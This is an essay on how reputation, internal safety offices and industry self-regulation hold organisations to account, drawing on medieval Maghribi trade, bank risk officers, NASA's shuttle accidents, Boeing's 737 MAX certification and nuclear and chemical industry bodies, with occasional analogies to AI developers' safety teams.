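*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) gives a well-known historical example of such a threat. It studies the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue's store of old papers. A merchant would send goods to an agent in a distant port to sell for him. The merchant could not see what price the goods had fetched, so the agent could under-report it or disappear with the money.

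Greif argued that the traders solved this problem with a "coalition", in which an agent who cheated one merchant could expect to lose work from the others as well. Suppose an agent works for five merchants and each is worth 10 a year to him. *R* is 10 if only the merchant he cheats drops him, and 50 if all five do. With *d* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.5, the threat of losing all five deters him from cheating for gains of up to 225, compared with 45 if he would lose only one.

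The four merchants who lost nothing need a reason to join the boycott. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) attributes their participation to self-interest. If everyone expects that nobody will hire a known cheat, he has no future business to protect, so he will cheat again in situations where another agent would stay honest. Because hiring him is riskier, merchants are better off choosing someone else, and nobody has to punish those who hire him.

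But the threat depends on what the merchants expect of one another. If they think only the victim will drop a dishonest agent, that agent still has plenty of business to lose elsewhere, so he is no riskier to hire than anyone else. Even if they expect a boycott, a merchant may keep a dishonest agent when replacing him would be expensive. *R* can therefore collapse within the same group if members stop believing that the others will act.

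Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, rejected this history. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accepted that some traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally, but this web was not exclusive and had no clear membership. In their view, the Maghribis combined reputation with law in much the same way as European merchants did.

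Much of the argument relies on a few letters. In one, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, defended himself against a charge of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money and complained that a former business associate was now ashamed to receive his letters. In another, he wrote that no one in those lands would go into partnership with him. Edwards and Ogilvie took a reference to a "court" to mean that someone had accused him in a court of law, which would make the gossip secondary. Greif replies that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered.

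As Greif reads them, the letters are good evidence that traders with no stake in the quarrel punished Abūn, but weaker evidence that the system was accurate. According to Jessica Goldberg's 2005 dissertation, which Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network.

In another case, from about 1040, a merchant in Fustat named Ya'qūb accused his Tunisian agent, Yahyā, of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. Yahyā wrote that people became "agitated and hostile" and that those who owed him money conspired to keep it. Edwards and Ogilvie see the case as an example of a legal system at work, since Ya'qūb had gone to court. Greif points out that Ya'qūb had already appealed to the court several times without getting his money. Ya'qūb then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahyā had done.

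Both descriptions fit, since Ya'qūb used the court and the threat of publicity together. Greif himself says that courts made cheating public and helped define what counted as cheating, and that he never claimed the traders did without them. Scholars still dispute how much the courts and the threat of publicity each contributed, and whether the Maghribis differed from Europeans.

Greif's best evidence on those points comes from counts. He found at most four legal disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, although the letters of two leading traders mention more than 550 associates. About 15 percent of the content of the traders' letters is about how other traders behaved, whereas a study of thousands of letters from one sixteenth-century Genoese archive found none that broadcast the details of a deal to outsiders. Greif counted between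 six and ten Muslims among those associates, under 2 percent, while in Genoa between 1155 and 1164, people from outside the city handled at least 18 percent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents.

The small number of lawsuits is ambiguous evidence. As Greif accepts, a court may hear few cases because it is useless or because it is so effective that nobody dares to cheat. Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that records from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in the synagogue store. Greif replies that many Arabic documents were found there, and that Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts.

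Goldberg's position lies between the two. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg, 2011) concludes that the business community did use reputation collectively to help enforce agreements, but in a rather different way from the one Greif proposed. A later book (Goldberg, 2012) describes merchants who relied on both gossip and legal mechanisms. The history is therefore fair evidence that a scattered group can make a lost reputation damaging, but weak evidence that it can do so without the backing of courts.

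The few cases that reached court also fit the deterrence condition. Greif notes that agents seem to have cheated when it was especially profitable. In a dispute from 1085, the accused had made a large profit by trading with Byzantine merchants. In another, a trader had sent his brother to Fustat with a very large sum, and the brother became an alchemist's pupil. In the formula's terms, the money made *G* large and the brother's new career made *d* small, since he no longer needed traders to trust him. But these cases do not show that the whole group's opinion mattered, because an agent who feared only his own employer would have been tempted in the same circumstances.

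The Maghribis also had advantages that few organisations share. Greif found that 71 percent of the regular traders acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa, so those who judged an agent's conduct were often agents themselves. The victim of a fraud was also a trader, with good reason to complain and friends to write to. The people a company harms often have no standing with its managers and may not know what has happened to them.

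### What organisations choose to answer for

A Maghribi agent mainly needed people to think him honest with money, but a large organisation can have a good reputation for science and a poor one for how it treats staff, and it may not care equally about both. Busuioc and Lodge (2016) argue in *The reputational basis of public accountability* that organisations answer selectively, putting most effort into defending the reputation they regard as central.

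Researchers have often found that many agencies volunteer information and many overseers fail to read it. This contradicts principal-agent theory, the standard account in political science, which predicts that agencies will try to avoid scrutiny while their overseers demand it. In that theory, someone delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and may exploit that advantage.

Busuioc and Lodge use reputation to explain when agencies account for themselves. Following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, they say that an agency may want to be known for its expertise, moral conduct, correct procedures or results. It will explain itself most readily where it has invested most in its reputation or where criticism is persistent. A food safety agency, for instance, will listen closely to scientific bodies that have no formal power over it, because it depends on them to endorse its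 expertise.

The European Central Bank shows how an organisation can use accountability to its own advantage. Critics complained that it made important decisions without a democratic mandate. Its president began to attend regular hearings at the European Parliament, although no rule required this. The hearings placed few constraints on the bank, and may have helped it to avoid stricter ones. Busuioc and Lodge cite a study of Dutch agencies in which most voluntary procedures were also less strict than those the law imposed. Still, voluntary steps are hard to take back, so an organisation may end up under more scrutiny than it intended.

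*R* therefore depends on what the breach is. An AI developer that prides itself on its research might respond quickly to a complaint about careless testing but ignore one about how it treats the workers who label its data, even if both complaints are true and equally serious.

Reviewers are selective too. According to Busuioc and Lodge, ombudsmen and auditors tend to be diligent because checking others is their main job and their reputation depends on it. Legislators and part-time board members, who are also judged on other work, often neglect checking until there is a scandal. In one study they describe, inspectors responsible for detecting industrial incidents concentrated on those that people outside the plant could notice, because missing one would embarrass the inspectors. This makes *p* high for visible faults and low for hidden ones, regardless of which are more dangerous.

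Their article draws together other people's studies, mostly of public agencies, and does not test the theory on new data. The theory can also be hard to disprove. In one group of studies, agencies answered criticism of their core work when their reputation for it was weak or still forming, but tended to stay silent when it was strong, unless the criticism was intense or persistent. Concern for reputation can explain either response after the event. To predict how an agency will respond, a researcher would have to establish beforehand which reputation it was worried about. Their related article, *Reputation and accountability relationships* (2016), describes reputation as a filter on outside demands and says the result depends on how much both sides have invested in it.

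The theory also allows for behaviour that the deterrence formula leaves out. Busuioc and Lodge, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, note that people who keep up a standard for an audience may come to believe in it. Someone who began testing products carefully to impress his colleagues may continue when nobody is watching, even if the formula implies that he should stop.

### Audiences that disagree

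The formula assumes that everyone who hears of a breach takes the same view of it, but audiences often disagree, as in Bovens's "problem of many eyes". Busuioc and Lodge give the example of a prison, where guards want a reputation for security, psychologists for rehabilitation and finance officers for value for money. Similarly, a sceptical public will criticise a parliamentary ombudsman who goes easy on members of parliament, but he will alienate the members he depends on if he is tough on them.

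Audiences can also change their minds. Before the financial crisis, the main audiences of bank regulators wanted light regulation, and harsh enforcement would probably have damaged a regulator's reputation. Afterwards the same audiences demanded strict regulation, and the British regulator became stricter. Before the crisis, the threat of a lost reputation had discouraged strict supervision when it might have been most useful.

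To allow for this, *R* has to be the net loss across all audiences. Suppose a company releases a model before it has finished testing it. Safety researchers withdraw cooperation worth 10 a year, but investors who admire the company's speed bring in an extra 6. *R* is then 4, the full loss is 36, and at *p* = 0.5 the threat deters the early release only if the company gains no more than 18 from it.

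If the investors bring in 12, *R* is −2 and the company benefits from being found out. A review body that publishes more about the breach then makes committing one more attractive. It is an empirical question whether customers and investors have punished AI developers for their lapses, but a safety team cannot assume that everyone will share its disapproval.

A written rule can reduce disagreement if managers accept it before they know whom it will inconvenience. If a company promises not to release a model that fails a certain test, then releases one anyway, critics can accuse it of breaking its word as well as taking a risk. The broken promise may bother some people who do not object to the risk.

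### Members who share the blame

The formula also treats *p* and *R* as independent. In practice, a larger *R* can reduce *p*, because the people best placed to expose a fault may lose their own reputations when it comes out.

Ashokkumar, Galaif and Swann (2019), in *Tribalism can corrupt*, investigated why people sometimes denounce immoral members of their group and sometimes protect them. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Why do groups protect immoral group members*, uses Penn State, an American university, as an example. In 2011 a football coach there was indicted on 52 counts of sexual abuse, and the university publicly condemned him and banned him from campus. Investigators then discovered that university officials had known about the abuse for years without reporting it. According to the article, members worry about their group's reputation and do whatever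 will protect it, even when that is immoral. The same concern could have led officials to hide the abuse until it became public and then to denounce the coach.

Suppose an employee discovers a fault. Reporting it would cost him *k*, his share of the damage to the organisation. If he says nothing, there is a probability *q* that it comes out anyway, in which case he loses *k* plus a further *m* for having hidden it. Silence is cheaper for him when

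*k* > *q*(*k* + *m*)

With *k* = 20, *q* = 0.3 and *m* = 30, he expects to lose 15 by keeping quiet and 20 by speaking up, so he keeps quiet. If *q* rises to 0.5, he expects to lose 25 by keeping quiet and is better off reporting the fault. An outside assessor with a good chance of finding the fault independently can therefore make insiders more willing to talk.

A harsher penalty can deter less if it leads staff to conceal more. In the earlier example, *R* = 10 and *p* = 0.8 deterred any gain up to 72. Suppose public anger doubles *R* to 20, but frightened staff become so secretive that *p* falls to 0.3. The full loss rises to 180, but the largest gain the threat can deter falls to 54. The decision-maker would now take the gain of 60 that he previously refused.

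People may keep quiet even when they have no shared reputation to protect. *Black sheep and walls of silence* (Muehlheusser and Roider, 2006) models teams, such as those in hospitals and police departments, whose honest members do not report colleagues who misbehave. An important part of the explanation is that members benefit from cooperating. A police officer may depend on a colleague for help in a dangerous arrest, and could lose that help by testifying against him. Officers almost never testify against each other in court, according to London Business School's *What the blue wall of silence means for police reform*, a report on a lecture by the economist Jean-Pierre Benoît.

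Colleagues may also think well of someone who hides a fault, according to *The downside of loyalty* (Roddel, 2021), a summary of research from the University of Notre Dame. The informal accountability that is supposed to discourage misconduct can then reward people who conceal it. This may happen even in a close group whose members value one another's respect, as Tsai's theory requires. West Gate's temple council posted donations on a wall for everyone to see, but nobody had a similar reason to publicise the village's embarrassments.

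Concern for their own reputation can also compromise overseers. Busuioc and Lodge point out that superiors are often reluctant to punish a subordinate because his failure suggests that they managed him badly. A safety team that approved a model and later discovers a dangerous fault has a similar problem, because announcing the fault means admitting that its tests missed it. An outside assessor who had no part in the approval has no such mistake to hide, though he is still exposed to capture.

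## Do auditors, risk officers and safety offices restrain the organisations they sit in?

Many organisations employ people to check the organisation's work. Internal auditors examine accounts and procedures, risk officers estimate how much a bank could lose, and safety offices look for dangers in a product or operation. All of them depend for their pay and staff on the organisation they check.

The existence of such an office says little about whether it restrains anyone, because organisations have other reasons for creating one.

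### Offices that exist for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt offices and procedures because regulators, professions and the public expect a respectable organisation to have them. The office makes the organisation look legitimate whether or not it improves the work. Managers keep it separate from the daily work because it might get in the way. Staff carry on with their old routines, inspections become rare or ceremonial, and everyone assumes that their colleagues are acting in good faith.

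This is decoupling, and it does not require anyone to be dishonest. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) point out in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* that people with too much information to take in may stick to what they know. The paper's example is university departments that advertise jobs openly while their heads still ask friends for leads.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the idea to legal compliance in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by American employers but did not spell out how to comply. Many responded by creating equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures as visible signs of good intentions. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges then came to treat these measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. An office like this can protect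 a company in court while its managers hire and promote as before. But Edelman thought some of these offices were more than symbolic, because staff hired for the sake of appearances sometimes took the job seriously and pressed for change.

An investigator has to find decisions that would have gone differently without an office to tell whether it works or exists for show. The number of refusals is a poor guide, because an office can also change what people submit to it. Suppose the safety offices at two companies each approved all 40 products they reviewed last year. Designers at one company had read the office's requirements and made 12 products safer before submitting them, while designers at the other had changed nothing because of the office.

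The investigator could compare early designs with the ones submitted, or look at what happened when the office disagreed with a senior manager. Researchers with data on many organisations can also check whether results changed after an organisation created or strengthened its office.

### Risk officers in banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, did this for American banks. They treated decoupling as the main alternative to their explanation, since banks might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with traders and executives. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

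Only 40 percent of these banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, during the financial crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli could not learn much from the title alone, so they built an index of how much the job mattered. It combined whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether he was an executive officer, whether he was among the five highest-paid executives, and how his pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

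Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was "tail risk", a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was about 13 percent lower, equivalent to a drop from the average of 4.7 percent to about 4.1 percent. That estimate compares each bank with itself in other years. When they did not adjust for permanent differences between banks, the difference was only 5.4 percent.

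Banks with stronger offices also did better in the crisis. Those whose index was one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11 percent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. The size of these differences should be interpreted with caution, according to the study.

One objection is that cautious banks may choose both safer investments and stronger risk officers. Some of the paper's own evidence suggests this. The banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk offices over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Banks with longer-serving chief executives also had weaker risk offices, so the people a risk officer is supposed to restrain may have some say in how strong that officer is.

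Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture of caution, but not the effect of a change in the bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year, making the officer appear responsible for the cut. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much *other* banks of similar size had strengthened their offices between 1998 and 2000. Those banks' reforms should not reflect this bank's appetite for risk. The results were similar, so a change in attitude is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, banks of similar size tend to have similar businesses and regulators, so the method may not remove every shared influence.

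It is less clear what the risk officers did. Banks with stronger offices seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant with fuller controls for bank size. When the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee were tested separately, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality. But when each bank was compared with itself over the longer period, neither measure was significant alone. Senior risk officers and attentive directors may need each other.

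Banks with strong risk offices had higher share returns than other banks during the crisis, but not in ordinary years. In terms of the deterrence formula, a bank that weakened its risk office in 2004 therefore had little reason to fear losing its standing with shareholders.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

If the chief executive wants growth and the risk officer wants caution, it should matter which of them the directors hear from. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined this in 85 large American banks, using share returns over the 18 months from July 2007, when the average bank in the group lost about a quarter of its value.

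Compared with the other banks, those whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. These figures adjust for size, capital and several other characteristics, and imply a gap of about 52 points between otherwise similar banks in the two groups.

This difference is very large, but only seven banks had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the gap. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no valid way to separate the effect of the reporting line from other features of the banks that chose it.

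Visible signs of commitment did not predict better returns. A risk officer's seat on the executive board made no significant difference. In most of the estimates that counted meetings, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns unless it met often. On the paper's figures, the relationship became positive only at six or seven meetings a year, and the average was about four. These results fit Meyer and Rowan's argument, since setting up a committee is easier than making it work.

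Reporting directly to the board is useful only if the directors want to hear about risks. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and worse on some measures. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholder wealth, which encouraged risks that later turned out badly. A risk officer reporting to such a board might have found it less cautious than the chief executive.

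### Giving someone the job

Kalev and colleagues provide better evidence that an office can change what an organisation does. They followed 708 American private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, using employers' reports to the federal government on the race and sex of their staff. In a survey, they asked the employers when they had adopted each of seven diversity programmes. Some programmes made a person or group responsible for progress, such as a full-time member of staff or a committee drawn from several departments. Others tried to change managers' attitudes through training or feedback in their performance reviews.

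The table shows the percentage change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after an employer adopted a programme. Dashes mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19 | +27 | +12 |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11 | +13 | +14 |
| Affirmative action plan | +9 | – | +4 |
| Diversity training | – | −7 | – |
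| Diversity feedback for managers | +6 | – | −8 |

A change in odds can look large even when the change in share is small. At the average employer that created a committee, the estimated share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and the share who were white women rose from 23 to 26 percent. The contrast between the programmes is still informative, because training was supposed to serve the same goal as the committees. Training was also associated with better results for white women where someone was responsible for diversity than where no one was.

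Kalev and colleagues explain this with Max Weber's argument that executives who want to achieve a specialised goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. Managers with production targets to meet tend to neglect a goal that is everyone's responsibility but nobody's main job. A committee or officer keeps checking on progress after the training day ends.

Like Ellul and Yerramilli, they compared each organisation with itself over time, so the main doubt is whether a new commitment to equality led some companies both to appoint a diversity officer and to promote more women. The outcome measure was also broad. The federal reports put every job above first-line supervisor in one category, so an employer could improve its figures by promoting people only into the lowest ranks of management.

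An earlier study by Edelman and Petterson, which the paper cites, suggests how these findings could be reconciled with Edelman's. They found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but did expand recruitment programmes, which in turn increased diversity. On this evidence, the office matters when it changes how the organisation does its work.

### Hotlines and what employees report

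An internal office also depends on staff to tell it what is going on. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to give employees a system for reporting concerns about accounting. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 of these companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems for its clients.

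A large number of reports could mean that a company has many problems, or that employees trust the system and managers fix things early. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and that the amounts involved were lower, which fits the second explanation better.

NAVEX Global (2018), which has a commercial interest in the subject, published an earlier summary of the research that showed modest effects. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 3.9 percent fewer pending material lawsuits the following year. Over three years, it was associated with 6.9 percent fewer such lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlement amounts.

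Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable, according to NAVEX, so well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. A company can also avoid a lawsuit without behaving any better, for instance by settling a complaint quietly. Stubben and Welch could not read the employees' reports, so it is hard to tell whether managers corrected the faults.

Only 0.7 percent of the reports were about accounting, although the law had required the reporting systems for accounting complaints. More than half were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. The proportion about accounting fell after 2010, when a new law offered money to people who took their evidence to the authorities. Some employees may have decided they had more to gain by going outside the company. Others may report nothing at all, because fear of retaliation discourages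 people from using internal channels, according to a review of research by IZA World of Labor.

### NASA's safety staff

Accident investigations show in more detail than the statistical studies how an office with the right people and a clear duty can still fail to speak up.

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which rubber rings were supposed to seal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how NASA and its contractor had come to accept damage to these rings. Engineers first found damage after a flight in 1981, studied it and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted and approved that too. Vaughan called this the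 "normalization of deviance". Nobody had to break the rules for it to happen, so a safety officer who checked only whether people were following procedures would have found little wrong.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because cold weather could stop the seals from working properly. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident (1986) found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to this discussion. It also criticised NASA for putting safety staff under the organisations whose work they were supposed to check.

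NASA also had an outside safety panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (Vaughan, 1990) compares the panel with NASA's internal offices. The internal staff were close to the work but depended on NASA for their resources and authority. The panel was more independent, but it relied on NASA for information and could easily miss a problem that NASA's own engineers no longer thought was serious.

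After the accident, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters whose head reported to the head of the agency, which seemed to solve the problem of the reporting line. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to assess the damage. Managers did not pursue their requests, and without photographs the engineers could not show that the crew was in danger. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

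The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Safety staff attended the meetings but remained passive. The board attributed this partly to their dependence on the shuttle programme, which provided much of their funding and most of the technical analysis they used. The headquarters safety office could set policy but had no direct authority over the safety staff who worked on the programme.

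This was the reverse of embedding in Tsai's sense, because the safety staff needed the managers' good opinion more than the managers needed theirs.

The board recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA gave this role to its chief engineer in 2005, and soon divided it among separate authorities for engineering, safety and health.

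### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Some internal reviewers have formal power because a regulator has delegated it to them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA used to appoint them itself and deal with them directly, but under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers.

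Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft, published in 2020, described several occasions when Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a problem and did not tell the agency.

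In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS to people outside the company. They worried that calling it a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to present it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to this.

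Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had reason to be careful about what they said. The committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of those who responded perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Their formal authority came from the FAA, so it also depended on the FAA's support. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists on safety issues after Boeing objected. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA's certification engineers had not fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing had not told them about important changes to it. An employee who considered defying his manager could not be confident that the FAA would understand the problem or support him.

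The NASA and Boeing investigations took place because people had died, so they are a poor guide to how often internal reviewers fail. Boeing's reviewers may have corrected many other faults that never became public. The cases are more useful for showing how people who knew about a danger, or could have found out about it, ended up saying nothing.

### What gives an office influence

**Reporting line.** The evidence from banks favours reporting to the board, but NASA's experience after Challenger suggests this is not enough. The head of its new safety office could speak to the head of the agency, but the staff who attended the shuttle meetings still depended on the programme. A reporting line needs to cover the staff who do the checking as well as their head.

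Evidence on the effect of a separate budget comes mainly from NASA, since none of the four statistical studies measured an office's budget. A separate budget matters partly because it pays for independent analysis. A safety officer with his own engineers can challenge a calculation, but one who has to borrow the programme's engineers may only be able to ask whether they are sure of it.

**Power to stop work.** NASA tested its new arrangement in June 2006, when officials met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded their opposition because they were worried about foam coming off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

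Their objection did not stop the launch, but unlike the silence of 2003, it forced Griffin to make the decision himself, knowing exactly who disagreed and why. If the crew had died, he would have found it hard to escape the blame. An office without a veto can therefore still make it personally riskier for a leader to ignore its advice. The diversity committees that Kalev and colleagues studied also seem to have worked mainly by monitoring progress and proposing changes, although a committee has many chances to be heard on a slow problem like unequal promotion, while a safety office may have only one before a launch.

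**Protection from retaliation.** Formal authority does not help reviewers much if using it can damage their careers. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with them. In 2024, an expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA found that the company had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising how it managed these employees, but that retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. An AI developer could leave the same gap if its safety team reported to the board but the head of product still set the team's pay.

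## Can an industry's own body or paid outside auditors police its members?

Internal reviewers depend on the company they review for their salaries and careers. Using outside reviewers reduces this dependence. Competitors can inspect one another through an industry body, or each company can pay an independent firm to inspect it. But competitors may care more about protecting their industry's image than about exposing its faults, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to please their clients.

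### How nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power and led to stricter rules for every plant in the country. Companies that ran other reactors realised that the worst operator among them could ruin them all. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set operating standards and check whether each company met them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of nuclear safety after the accident, takes its title from this shared danger.

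INPO is embedding in Tsai's sense, because every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it and their senior executives sit on its board. It is less clearly encompassing, because it covers the whole industry but people who live near the reactors are not part of it. Residents and operators largely share an interest in preventing a meltdown, but their interests coincide less on how much the public should know.

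About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team is made up of INPO's own staff and experienced people on loan from other nuclear companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. They watch the plant's operators at work and go through its records. They then discuss any problems they find with the company's managers, including its chief executive, and the company has to say how it will fix them. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

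The public does not see these ratings, but INPO presents them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting. Those who run the best plants can enjoy their colleagues' respect, while those who run the worst have to face the comparison in front of their peers. This works much like the temple wall in West Gate, except that only members see the ratings. Afterwards, INPO can send people to help a struggling plant, and other executives can press its chief executive to improve.

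This pressure does not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. In a report to the company early in 1988, INPO called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's chairman retired within months. INPO's disapproval probably helped to remove him, but only after the NRC had shut the plant.

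### The regulator and the insurer behind INPO

The NRC can fine an operator or close its plant, and INPO can draw on that power by reporting its findings to the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox 2000) reports that INPO had done so twice, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The paper also cites Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". This is Bovens's accountability in the shadow of hierarchy, since an executive who ignores INPO risks intervention by the NRC, which he cannot ignore.

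Insurance adds a financial penalty. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants against damage, and most of this insurance comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly. The insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating can therefore raise a company's premiums as well as damage its reputation, and a company that left INPO could struggle to stay insured.

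Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Nearly all the operators joined at once, so there are no similar companies outside INPO to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its own rules during the same period. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had been leaking for years, and neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had stopped it.

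### The chemical industry's velvet glove

The chemical industry tried something similar without the inspectors or the regulator. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 to 14 percent. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

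Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but did not limit how much they could pollute. For example, one code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox point out that a company could achieve this by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, its chief executive signed the result, and nobody else had to check it.

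The association relied on informal accountability to get members to follow the codes. It held thousands of meetings a year at which companies could compare experiences, and it regarded embarrassment in front of other executives as its best means of pressure. In its first decade it expelled no members for breaking the codes. One of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can agree to punish one another.

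### What happened to pollution

Many chemical companies never joined the association, so Responsible Care can be tested by comparing members with non-members, which is not possible for INPO. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants have to report their emissions of certain chemicals. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.

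Large plants usually emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size and type would be expected to emit, and subtracted this from what it did emit. If plants like it typically emit 100 units and it emits 130, its relative emissions are 30. (They then put these differences on a common scale and averaged them across each company's plants.)

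Large companies, well-known companies and companies with high relative emissions were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox found no sign with either method that the programme had helped.

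The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could still have pointed to an impressive record. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led critics to concentrate on companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

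Companies also chose whether to join, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A company that found pollution unusually hard to reduce might have joined to learn from others, in which case joining didn't cause its slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used facts about a company's *other* plants to predict whether it would join.

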